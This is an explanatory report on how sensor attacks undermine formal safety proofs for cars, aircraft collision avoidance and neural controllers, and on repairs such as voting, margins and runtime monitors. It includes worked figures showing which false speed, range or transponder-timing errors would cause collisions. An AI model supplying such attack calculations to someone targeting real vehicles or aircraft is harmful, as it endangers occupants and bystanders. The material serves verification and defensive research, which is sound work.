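# Sensor attacks on formally verified autonomous systems: how safety proofs fail and how they can be repaired

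## What a safety proof assumes about sensors

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a stated requirement. For a self-driving car, an aircraft or a robot, the requirement is most often that the machine never enters a dangerous state, such as a car hitting the vehicle ahead or two aircraft coming too close. Such a machine perceives its surroundings only through sensors, so a proof about its behaviour must include an assumption about them. A sensor attack is a deliberate change to what a sensor reports, made through the physical world, the signal or the data link. If the change makes the assumption false, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the real machine.

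*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) lists several such attacks that researchers have demonstrated on real equipment. Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software controls a physical process. Cao and colleagues manipulated an autonomous vehicle's distance measurements by shining a laser into its lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected light. Humphreys and colleagues showed how false GPS signals could draw a yacht's autopilot off course, and Son and colleagues showed how to crash a quadcopter by interfering with its gyroscope.

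### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front, illustrates the relevant parts of a control system. The two cars and the road are the plant, or the physical system under control. Sensors measure the gap and the speed. The software uses these readings to compute a state estimate, an approximation of where the car is and how fast it is going. The controller uses the estimate to compute a throttle or brake command. The car's motion then changes the gap, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command affects what the sensors measure next.

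Now suppose that the physical gap is 40 metres but the controller receives a sensed value of 60. The controller speeds the car up, which would be the right command at 60 metres. The physical gap then shrinks further, even though everything downstream of the sensor has worked as designed.

### "After every possible run"

A safety proof establishes a conditional: if the start condition holds, then after every possible run of the system the safety condition holds. In differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix program steps with differential equations, it looks like this:

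start → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here "ctrl" is one action of the controller, "plant" is a stretch of physical motion, the star repeats the pair any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every run". For the cruise control, "start" might require a gap long enough to stop in, and "safe" a gap greater than zero. The model deliberately leaves many things unspecified, such as how hard the car in front brakes (up to some limit), and the proof has to cover every possibility the model allows.

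*On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) describes how KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, uses mathematical induction to cover infinitely many runs. The user supplies a loop invariant, a condition meant to hold at the start of every cycle. The prover must then establish that the start condition implies the invariant, that one cycle preserves it, and that the invariant implies safety. The second step depends on the sensors. A cycle preserves the invariant only if the command suits the car's physical state, but the controller computes that command from sensed values. The induction therefore fails without a premise relating the sensed values to the physical state.

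The alternative to a proof is to drive the car and count failures, but that takes a very large number of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fatal failures happen no more than once in 100 million miles on average, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. (If the true rate were exactly one per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing none over that distance would be e⁻³, about 5 per cent.) Kalra's 2016 study of autonomous vehicles, which Xiang and colleagues cite, put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take a test fleet tens or hundreds of years. Those miles would also test the car only in conditions that happened to arise on the road, and an attacker can create different ones.

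### Forms of the sensor assumption

Let x be the physical value of a quantity and y the sensed value. The simplest premise is y = x. Xiang and colleagues point out that models in this logic typically use a single variable for both, so the proof never states the assumption. They use two variables and write the equality explicitly. An attack on a sensor can then be modeled by deleting the equality for that sensor and letting its sensed value be anything.

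Real sensors are never exact, so a more careful proof assumes only that the error stays within a fixed bound, |y − x| ≤ ε. If the lidar is never off by more than 0.3 metres, the controller can treat every gap as 0.3 metres shorter than the reading. The guarantee still holds, but the vehicle leaves more empty road than it would with an exact sensor. Robustness certificates for image-recognition networks rest on a similar assumption, with ε limiting how much the image can change.

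Some sensors have no hard limit to their error. A neural network that estimates a vehicle's position from a camera image may be nearly right on almost every frame and very wrong on a few. For these sensors, engineers assume that |y − x| ≤ ε holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Some perception contracts, which specify for each true state what a camera system may report, rest on bounds of this kind. Assuming that a bound holds for a whole run with 99 per cent probability is much stronger than assuming that it holds for each reading with the same probability. If δ is 1 per cent for each reading and the camera delivers ten readings a second, a minute of driving contains 600 readings and, on average, up to six breaches of the bound. If breaches occur at the full 1 per cent rate and the errors are independent, the chance of a minute without a breach is about 0.2 per cent.

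A proof can also assume that at most s of the p sensors are wrong, without limiting the size of their errors. Suppose three sensors measure the same gap and report 40, 40.2 and 90 metres. The median is 40.2, so the false reading does almost no harm. In general, the median of p direct readings stays within the range of the correct ones as long as p is at least 2s + 1. With two sensors and one false reading, software can detect the disagreement but cannot determine which reading to discard.

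Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues (2015), in *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how an assumption about the number of trustworthy sensors can fail even in a car with redundant sensors. Their example car follows another, measuring distance with a lidar and a car-to-car radio link, and speed with a magnetic speedometer and GPS. They write that state estimation methods implicitly assume that the set of sensors stays the same and that at least half of it is trustworthy. Reliability engineers instead ask which components are likely to fail, add spares, and treat the data from any sensor that has not failed as sound. If fog disables the lidar, the car still has a working distance sensor by the reliability analysis, the radio link. But outsiders can reach that link, and anyone who forges its messages then controls all the car's information about distance. Each analysis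 is reasonable on its own, but one can undermine another. Ruchkin and colleagues propose writing down the assumptions and guarantees of every analysis in a formal language so that a program can find these conflicts.

### How a guarantee fails

A guarantee about a machine can fail because the proof is wrong, due to an error in the derivation or a bug in the prover. It can also fail because the software differs from the model, or because an assumption in the proof doesn't hold in the real world. The software differs from the model if, for example, the model computes with exact real numbers while the car runs compiled code that rounds them.

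A sensor attack can succeed even when the proof is correct and the code has no bugs, because it violates an assumption about the sensors that the proof depends on. If engineers rerun the prover and compare the code with the model after a crash caused by such an attack, the proof will still pass and the code will still match.

A correct proof can leave out major risks even when nobody is attacking the system. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail through its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the success of the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even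 a perfect proof of the code would not have reduced the remaining 80 per cent or so.

A proof can also fail to apply to the real world because its designers assumed too much. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a faulty controller that never brakes, yet a prover will certify it as safe because the model assumes that obstacles always move out of its way. A prover will also certify a faulty controller if the assumptions leave braking as the only thing the car can do, but the proof then establishes nothing about the controller's choices. If the assumptions rule out every behaviour, any requirement is trivially true. Selvaraj and colleagues prove two theorems that give conditions, which KeYmaera X can check, that a model with either flaw will not meet. These checks help designers catch such mistakes, but they concern how the assumptions fit the controller and the invariant. No prover can settle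 whether a particular lidar on a particular road satisfies the assumptions. Designers still need some assumptions, because no controller is safe if an obstacle may appear directly in front of a moving car at any moment.

### What the attacker can do

The harm caused by a false premise depends on who makes it false. A threat model specifies what the attacker can change and within what limits, starting with which sensors the attacker can reach and how far the readings can move. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can compromise some subset of the sensors and set their readings to any value. They do not specify how the attacker does this.

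Ruchkin and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access and knowledge. An attacker with access to the car's internal network, which carries sensor readings to the brake controller, can forge any reading and easily cause a failure. The researchers doubt that such full access is always realistic in a moving vehicle. They consider it more plausible that attackers have fewer means but have studied similar cars and know, for instance, about lidar and fog. In work on neural networks, attackers may know much more, up to every parameter of the network they attack.

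Whether the attacker must avoid detection also makes a large difference. Many systems compare each reading with a prediction from the previous estimate and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. A measured gap that jumps from 40 metres to 90 in one cycle would trigger the alarm, but a small error in every cycle might not, and these errors can accumulate.

An attack that works on stored images may fail completely on the road. Altering a stored image takes only access to the file. To produce the same alteration through a camera lens, an attacker has to put something in front of the camera, such as light, paint or a printed object, and the effect has to last as distance, angle and daylight change.

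A defence proved against a strong attacker also holds against every weaker one. A demonstrated attack, however, should worry the designer more if the attacker needed less to carry it out.

### Noise and attack at equal size

Engineers already allow for sensor error, but an attack can produce a much larger accumulated error than random noise, even when each reading is off by the same amount. Suppose a car's software tracks its position by adding up 100 speed readings, taken one second apart, and each reading is off by 0.5 metres per second. If the sign of each error is random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical position error at the end is 0.5 × √100 = 5 metres. If an attacker gives every error the same sign, the position error is 0.5 × 100 = 50 metres.

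The same thing happens inside a single reading made up of many numbers, such as an image. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with weight +1 or −1, and every pixel changes by ε. Changes with random signs typically move the sum by 100ε, while changes whose signs match the weights move it by 10,000ε. For d pixels the ratio is √d, so it grows with the camera's resolution. Near a given image, a neural network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so it can give steady answers under random noise and a wrong one under a chosen perturbation of the same size.

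Sensor noise doesn't depend on the traffic, but an attacker can wait to interfere until the car in front brakes. Ruchkin and colleagues note that failure analysis often assumes faults are random and independent. Under that assumption, two sensors that each fail in one hour out of a thousand will both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. That estimate doesn't apply if an attacker deliberately interferes with both.

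A fixed bound ε on sensor error covers both noise and attacks, provided the attacker keeps the error within ε. A bound that holds only with probability 1 − δ is less reliable under attack, because it applies only to the conditions in which δ was measured, and an attacker can aim for the cases where the error exceeds the bound.

### The same dispute about AI in general

How much a proof about a model guarantees in the real world is also disputed in AI safety more broadly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes equipping AI systems with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves, relative to the model, that the system meets the specification. Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so any guarantee inherits the model's errors, and notes that autonomous vehicles still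 come with no formal guarantee that they will not crash. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the biological modelling some of these proposals require is wildly beyond current science. Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50" can be true and sufficient even when the precise temperature is unknown. She adds that a monitor can compare incoming data with the model and switch to a backup controller when they diverge. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models of this sort are feasible. Sensor attacks complicate both parts of Ammann's reply, because a bound is sound only if it includes the readings an attacker can produce, and a monitor that depends on the compromised sensors may not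 detect a divergence. The disagreement is still unresolved in 2026, and a test on physical machines has become less likely in the near term. The British research agency ARIA runs a £59 million programme based on these ideas. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has cancelled a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications because AI progressed faster than it had projected, though existing cyber-physical projects will run to completion. The programme has turned to cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann keeps physical systems as a later goal. She also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

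## A car that brakes for an obstacle, and a false speed reading

A car driving straight towards a fixed obstacle is about the simplest machine whose safety proof a sensor attack can defeat. Xiang and colleagues take the example from André Platzer, who developed differential dynamic logic. The car can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B, and its software chooses between the two at least once every ε seconds. (Here ε is the length of this control interval, not a bound on sensor error.)

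### Reading the model

Models in differential dynamic logic are called hybrid programs. Seven kinds of statement are enough to write one.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := θ | give x the value of the expression θ |
| x := * | give x any real value |
| ?φ | continue only if φ is true; otherwise discard this run |
| x′ = θ & φ | let x change at the rate θ for any length of time, as long as φ stays true |
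| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α* | run α any number of times, including none |

Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the acceleration and t a clock. The whole car then fits in four lines, where ψ is a condition explained below:

```
accel:  ?ψ; a := A
brake:  a := −B
ctrl:   (accel ∪ brake); t := 0
plant:  d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  (v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε)
```

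The safety condition is d > 0. The start condition is 2Bd > v², which means that the car could still stop in time if it braked at once. The condition ψ is the guard on acceleration:

2Bd > v² + (A+B)(Aε² + 2vε)

The car may accelerate or brake when the guard is true, but it must brake when the guard is false. The proof has to cover both choices, so a single proof applies to every driver or program that never accelerates while the guard is false, regardless of how it chooses when the guard is true.

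### Why the guard is enough

A car that brakes at rate B from speed v travels v²/(2B) before it stops. It can stop in time if this is less than d, the distance to the obstacle, or equivalently if 2Bd − v² is greater than zero. We can think of 2Bd − v² as a reserve that must never run out.

Braking leaves the reserve unchanged, because 2Bd and v² both fall at the rate 2Bv. Acceleration reduces it at the rate 2(A+B)v. Since the speed also rises during the interval, the total reduction over ε seconds is (A+B)(Aε² + 2vε), which is the last term of the guard. The guard therefore permits acceleration only when the reserve is large enough for a full interval of acceleration, and a shorter interval uses less.

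This gives the loop invariant for the induction, 2Bd > v². It holds at the start by assumption, and each cycle preserves it, whether the car brakes or accelerates. It also implies d > 0, because v² cannot be negative. The only hard step is proving that each cycle preserves the invariant, and that proof works only if the d and v in the guard are the car's real distance and speed.

### One false reading

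In an example calculated for this report, a car with A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The left side of the guard is 2 × 6 × 40 = 480, and the right side is 20² + 8 × (0.5 + 20) = 564. The guard is false, so the car brakes and stops after 33.3 metres, 6.7 metres short of the obstacle.

Suppose that the speed sensor reports 10 m/s. The right side drops to 10² + 8 × (0.5 + 10) = 184, so the guard is true and the car may accelerate. If it does, half a second later it is travelling at 21 m/s and has 29.75 metres left, but it needs 36.75 metres to stop. Even if the sensor recovers at that moment and the car brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h.

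Lowering the reading by 9 or 10 per cent, instead of halving it, is enough if the attacker does it at the right moment, because at 40 metres the guard passes for any sensed speed below about 18.2 m/s. A reading that is too high only makes the car brake too early, which cannot cause a collision in this model, though the model has no traffic behind the car.

To represent this, the model needs separate physical and sensed variables. The guard uses the sensed values, v_s and d_s, and the equations of motion use the physical ones, v_p and d_p. In the unattacked car, every control step begins with v_s := v_p and d_s := d_p. An attack on the speed sensor replaces the first assignment with v_s := *, so the controller may receive a different arbitrary speed in every cycle. The plant stays the same because a false reading can affect the car's motion only through the controller's commands. The new assignment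 makes the safety formula false, and the run with the 10 m/s reading is a counterexample.

### Robust safety

Xiang and colleagues call a system robustly safe against an attack on certain sensors if the safety of the original system implies the safety of the attacked one. The braking car is not robustly safe against an attack on its speed sensor.

The conditional form lets an engineer analyse an attack on a machine that nobody has proved safe. But a car that crashes even with perfect sensors also counts as robustly safe, because the "if" part is false. So the property is useful only when there is some other reason to trust the unattacked machine.

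To prove robust safety, Xiang and colleagues compare runs of the two programs. Two programs are equivalent on a set of variables if every run of either one has a matching run of the other, with the same values for those variables at the start and after each cycle. Suppose the original and attacked programs are equivalent on all the variables in the start and safety conditions. If a run of the attacked program ended in a collision, a matching run of the original would too, so the original would also be unsafe. Equivalence is a stricter test than robust safety, because an attack can change a variable without making the system unsafe.

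Their first proof technique, decomposition, compares the programs piece by piece. If the attack affects only the piece that reads the speed, and this piece still passes on the correct value, the later pieces receive the same inputs as before and can do the same things. Corresponding pieces have to agree on every variable that a later piece reads.

Decomposition is easy to apply but works best when the attack affects a small part of the system. The other technique, self-composition, can handle effects that spread further. It comes from information security, where researchers use it to show that untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted outputs. The engineer builds one program containing two copies of the car, one with true readings and one under attack, and renames the second copy's variables. KeYmaera X must then prove that if the important variables start equal in the two copies, they are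 equal after every cycle. This turns a comparison of two programs into an ordinary safety question about a single program, which the prover can already handle.

Hybrid programs leave choices open. If one copy brakes while the other accelerates, their speeds and positions will differ even without an attack. Xiang and colleagues therefore make both copies take the same choices and run for the same length of time in each cycle. They used this technique to prove that a false reading from a cabin temperature sensor cannot affect a car's speed or position. But the technique assumes that the attacker cannot influence the choices. To test whether the false temperature could disrupt the software that decides when to brake, the model needs to describe that software in more detail.

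### Anti-lock brakes, an airliner and a shared bus

Xiang and colleagues apply these techniques to three designs. The first is an anti-lock brake, which switches braking on and off so that the wheels keep turning while the car slows down. Its software uses the sensed speeds of the wheel and the car to compute how much the wheel is slipping, and compares the result with a target. The safety condition is that the wheel does not lock while the car is moving fast. Shoukry and colleagues had already shown that an electromagnetic device near the wheel-speed sensor can replace its signal with a false one. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the design with one wheel-speed sensor is not robustly safe. They prove that a design with three sensors and a majority vote is robustly safe if only one sensor is compromised.

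The anti-lock model also shows that robust safety can mean little on its own. Its start condition requires only that the wheel's speed is not negative, so the car may start at high speed with a wheel that isn't turning, which already violates the safety condition. As written, the unattacked brake is therefore unsafe, and any version of it is trivially robustly safe. The comparison between the two voting programs doesn't depend on the start condition, so the result about voting still holds, but the brake still needs a better start condition and a proof that it works.

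The second case is the Boeing 737 MAX, for which a proof of safety was impossible from the start. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. On many of these aircraft, MCAS acted on only one of the two sensors that measured this angle. In two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. Nobody had attacked the sensors, but a forged reading would have had the same effect on the software.

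Verifying the flight dynamics of such an aircraft is an open problem. Xiang and colleagues leave the dynamics, the pilots' inputs and MCAS itself as unspecified blocks, and model only how the sensor readings reach MCAS. Boeing's proposed fix included comparing the two sensors' readings. In the model, MCAS receives zero whenever the readings disagree. The researchers prove that this design is robustly safe if one sensor is compromised.

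In the model, one of the two sensors may be wrong even before an attack, so the original system already includes cycles in which the readings disagree and MCAS receives zero. Because of the "if" in the definition, the proof assumes that the aircraft flies safely in those cycles. The comparison fails if both sensors are wrong but agree, either by chance or because an attacker makes them agree.

The third case is a car whose acceleration commands and cabin thermostat share one internal communication line, or bus. The bus carries one message per cycle, with a header that marks its type, and acceleration commands have priority. Xiang and colleagues use self-composition and KeYmaera X to prove that a compromised temperature sensor cannot change the car's position, speed or acceleration. The attacker in this model can falsify the temperature reading but cannot write a header or send a message.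 Ruchkin and colleagues consider a stronger attacker who can forge messages on the car's internal network, so the proof does not cover that attacker.

### Voting with real sensors

Xiang and colleagues propose voting as the repair for both the braking car and the anti-lock brake. Their rule for the brake uses sensor 1 if it equals sensor 2 or sensor 3, and sensor 2 otherwise. When at most one sensor is false, the other two equal the physical value, and the rule always returns that value. The rest of the program then receives the same input with or without the attack, so the proof follows by decomposition.

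One of the two assumptions behind this argument is that the attacker controls only one sensor, since two sensors that give the same false reading will outvote the correct one. Xiang and colleagues suggest measuring speed by different mechanisms, which should at least make it harder for one device to disturb two sensors.

The other assumption is that sensors not under attack give exactly equal readings, but real sensors don't. Suppose the braking car uses this rule while traveling at 20 m/s. Sensor 1 reads 20.0, sensor 3 reads 20.1, and the attacker sets sensor 2 to 10. Sensor 1 matches neither of the others, so the rule picks sensor 2 and the controller receives 10 m/s. If every sensor has some noise, sensor 1 will almost never match another exactly. The rule will then nearly always pick sensor 2, so an attacker who controls that sensor will control the speed reading.

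Taking the median instead would keep the result within the range of the uncompromised readings. But the median can still differ slightly from the true speed, and the attacker can shift it within that range. The attacked and unattacked programs are then no longer exactly equivalent, so this proof of robust safety fails. The guard also needs a margin for the remaining error in the speed.

### Attacks of limited size

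The later paper *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of how much safety an attack removes. The attacker it models can shift a reading by at most a fixed amount, for example to avoid setting off an alarm. The model keeps v_s := * but follows it with a test that discards any value too far from v_p.

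They measure safety in two ways. Forward safety is the shortest distance between the states a system can reach and the unsafe states. Backward safety is the shortest distance between the permitted starting states and the starting states from which the system could become unsafe. Their introductory example is a cooling system that starts at 100 degrees and must never exceed 105. The controller reads the temperature at least once a minute and turns on the cooling if the reading is above 100. Without cooling, the temperature rises by 1 degree a minute, so it never exceeds 101, and the forward safety is 4 degrees. Any starting temperature up to 105 would be acceptable, so the backward safety is 5 degrees.

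Suppose an attacker can shift the reading by 0.3 degrees. The room may then be at 100.3 while the sensor shows 100, and the temperature can climb to 101.3. Forward safety falls to 3.7 degrees, or 92.5 per cent of its original value. Backward safety stays at 5, because the system still recovers from any start up to 105.

For a more complicated system, it can be hard to work out which states are reachable under attack, so Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues use a bound that is easier to prove. Two systems are at forward distance D if every state the attacked system can reach lies within D of some state the original can reach. Forward safety then falls by at most D. The backward distance does the same for dangerous starting states. The researchers express both distances in differential dynamic logic as statements of the form "for every run of the attacked program there is a run of the original such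 that ...", and give proof rules for them.

The researchers apply the method to the braking car, with A, B and ε all equal to 1. The original guard leaves no margin, and both measures of safety are zero. An error of up to 1 m/s in the speed reading is enough to make the car unsafe. The researchers then change the guard so that the controller treats the car as 2 m/s faster than the sensor reports, and they require a longer starting distance, 2d > (v + 2)². The modified car has a forward safety of 2 metres. Under the same attack, they find a forward distance of 1.5, so the car stays safe and loses at most 75 per cent of its margin.

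A calculation made for this report suggests that the real loss is zero. With these constants the reserve is 2d − v², and the new start condition puts it above 4. Under the attack, the guard permits acceleration only if the reserve is above 6v + 7, and one interval of acceleration uses at most 4v + 2. The reserve therefore never drops below 4, and the car never comes within 2 metres of the obstacle. This is expected, because the guard allows for a speed error of 2 m/s and the attacker can cause an error of only 1 m/s. The bound of 75 per cent is still correct, and the researchers warn that their bounds may not be tight. They computed the two sets of reachable states in advance and used KeYmaera X only to check the distance between them.

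For backward safety, the car must meet a stricter requirement, staying more than half a metre from the obstacle. The backward safety is then √2, the backward distance is 1, and the loss is at most about 71 per cent. These figures depend on the choice of units, because they combine metres of distance with metres per second of speed. With the speed in kilometres per hour, the same car would have a backward safety of 1.5.

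Their other case study is a 100-gallon tank that holds 50 pounds of dissolved salt and must always hold at least 20. While the sensor shows 25 pounds or more, a weaker solution flows in and the mixture drains at the same rate. Otherwise the flow stops. The attacker can shift the reading by up to 3 pounds. The researchers prove a forward distance of 3 and a backward distance of 0, so the attack adds no dangerous starting levels. The forward bound is again loose. The incoming solution has the concentration of a tank holding 25 pounds, so the salt level drifts towards 25 and never passes it, whatever the sensor shows. The braking car is harder to protect because it has no such equilibrium.

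In *Attacking a Feedback Controller* (2015), Tiwari tested an adaptive cruise control with a falsified speed sensor, using a model checker, a program that searches a model for runs ending in an unsafe state. With errors of up to 2.2 m/s, the search found a collision after six seconds. With errors of up to 2.1 m/s, it found none, though this is weaker than a proof because the search covered a limited time and checked the cars only every two seconds. The controller's formula suggests why the limit is near these values. The controller normally settles at a gap of 10 metres plus one metre for each m/s of speed, and every 1 m/s of under-reading shortens that gap by 4 metres. An error of 2.5 m/s would therefore leave no gap at a standstill, and a somewhat smaller error is enough to cause a collision if the car in front brakes at a bad moment.

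The timing of the attack also matters in Tiwari's model, where the controller is most vulnerable just after it takes over. If the attacker waits even two seconds, the controller will have moved to a safer distance, and only an error of more than 2.6 m/s can cause a collision within six seconds. Lanotte, Merro and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)*, build timing into the definition of an attack. They group attacks by which devices the attacker can reach and when, and prove that a system which tolerates the most powerful attack in a group tolerates all the others. A designer can then check one worst case per group without guessing what the attacker will do.

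Tiwari suggests a monitor that discards speed readings with an error above 2.1 m/s. To detect these errors, the monitor would need a second, uncompromised source for the speed.

### A neural driver with exact inputs

KeYmaera X can now handle much more realistic driving than a car and a fixed obstacle. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a car in a single highway lane never hits the car ahead of it or behind it, however long the trip. The other car may brake and accelerate freely within physical limits, and the controlled car's braking force and reaction time may vary within bounds. The controller can be a neural network that selects braking, accelerating or neither, as long as its selections meet a condition derived from the proof.

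The assumption about sensing is much less flexible. The model has one variable for each car's position and one for its speed. The equations of motion and the controller both use these variables, and the network receives them as inputs, so there is no separate sensed value in which an error could appear. Up to T seconds may pass between observations, so the controller may act on old information, but each observation is exact when it arrives.

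Prebet and colleagues then checked two trained networks against the condition, and both failed. Their verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the first network could choose an unsafe action. That network crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead made an emergency stop. They then added a runtime monitor, which checks every action against the condition and brakes instead if the action fails. With the monitor, there were no crashes.

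The simulator gave the monitor correct positions and speeds. On the road, the monitor would have to check its condition using the same sensor data as the network. If an attacker made the gap look longer than it was, the network could choose to accelerate and the monitor would allow it, as the simple guard did when the sensor reported 10 m/s.

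## Aircraft collision avoidance: verified advice from unauthenticated radio replies

An airliner's collision avoidance system depends on the aircraft it is trying to avoid, whereas the braking car measured its speed and distance with its own sensors. The system sends a short radio signal, and the transponder (an automatic radio responder) on each nearby aircraft replies. The system uses these replies to work out whether two aircraft are about to come too close and, if so, tells the pilot to climb or descend. The replies carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them, yet pilots must obey the system at once, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise.

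### Range, height and advice

The system finds the range by timing the reply. A transponder waits for a fixed delay before it answers, 128 microseconds for the modern type (Mode S) and 3 for an older type (Mode C). If ΔT is the time between question and answer and c is the speed of light, the range is

R = (c/2) × (ΔT − delay)

The factor of one half accounts for the signal travelling out and back. A reply that arrives 10 microseconds too early therefore makes the sender look 1.5 km closer than it is.

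The system relies on whatever height the other aircraft reports in its reply. An antenna array estimates the direction, with errors of up to 27 degrees. These errors hardly matter for an airliner, because the advice concerns only climbing and descending.

Almost every commercial aircraft today carries TCAS II, a version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) describes its rules. Roughly, the system divides the range by the closing speed to get the time until the aircraft meet. Two aircraft 6 km apart and closing at 200 m/s have 30 seconds. When the time falls below a limit of 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew gets a warning called a traffic advisory. At 15 to 35 seconds, the system can issue a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb", but only if it also predicts that the vertical distance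 between the aircraft as they pass will be below a limit of 300 to 700 feet. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend.

ACAS X is a newer family of systems, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed with MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It replaces the fixed rules with a large table of scores.

| System | Aircraft | Advice | How it chooses |
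|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Airliners in service | Climb or descend | Fixed rules and thresholds |
| ACAS Xa | Large crewed aircraft | Climb or descend | Precomputed table |
| ACAS Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Turn left or right | Precomputed table, which researchers have compressed into neural networks |

The formal proofs concern the ACAS X family. Longo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ACAS X was not yet in operation and that TCAS II would stay in use for decades after it arrives.

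Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how engineers compute such a table. They divide all possible encounters into a finite number of states s and give every advisory a in every state a score Q(s, a), which starts at zero. Then they repeatedly apply the update

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

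Here R is the immediate reward, with penalties for collisions and needless alerts. T is the probability that advisory a leads to state s′ one second later, and γ is a factor slightly below one that makes the scores converge. The maximum is over the advisories a′ available in the next state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score. The table therefore balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert, and it can perform well on average and still give dangerous advice in a few states.

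### When "climb" is safe

Jeannin and colleagues looked for such states in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They modelled an encounter in differential dynamic logic and used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that an advisory is safe under a specified condition. The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

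Suppose that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. It is at horizontal distance r, closes at speed w and starts at height h above the pilot's own aircraft. The system says "climb", and the pilot accelerates upwards at a given minimum rate until the aircraft reaches the target climb speed. Let z(t) be the least height that the aircraft can have gained on the intruder after t seconds. The advice is safe if

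z(t) − h > 100 feet at every time t when |r − wt| ≤ 500 feet

The aircraft must climb clear of the intruder before the two come close horizontally, and must stay clear until they have passed each other.

For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 800 ft/s. The pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s², to a climb of 25 ft/s (1,500 feet per minute). Reaching that speed takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet take another 2.4 seconds, so the pilot needs about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet. The intruder must then be more than 500 feet away horizontally, so the advice is safe only if the range is above about 4,940 feet, or 1.5 km, when the pilot starts to respond.

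Jeannin and colleagues compared their condition with the advice in a development version of the real table and found states in which the two conflicted. Such a conflict is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that the aircraft would collide, because the condition assumes that the pilot keeps following one advisory, and the real system may issue a better one a second later. A longer 2017 version of the paper also covers sequences of advisories.

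Like the model of the neural driver, this model has no separate sensed values, so the proof assumes that the system has the intruder's exact position. Suppose the range in the example is really 4,000 feet but the system measures 6,000. The condition holds for the measured range, but the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after 4.4 seconds, when the aircraft has climbed only about 70 feet. A reply that arrives 4 microseconds late is enough to produce this 2,000-foot error.

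### Networks that pass their tests and still collide

Julian and Kochenderfer studied the effects of replacing the table with neural networks. An ACAS X table is too large for the limited memory of many certified aircraft computers, and a network that approximates it can be a thousand times smaller. In VerticalCAS, a simplified vertical system they built, nine networks shrink the table from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and agree with it 94.9 per cent of the time.

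Much of the early work on verifying such networks proved properties of one network at one moment. For example, Katz and colleagues showed that prototype ACAS Xu networks advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call these properties sanity checks. A network can give sensible advice at each moment and still steer an aircraft into a collision, for example by changing its advice every second.

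To cover a whole encounter, they use reachability analysis. They divide the possible encounters into small cells and use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell. From the equations of motion, they compute which cells the aircraft could be in one second later. They repeat the calculation from those cells until they reach a collision cell or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops changing and contains no collision cell, the system is safe for all later times. The method counts some unreachable states as reachable, so it may raise false alarms, but a "safe" result is reliable.

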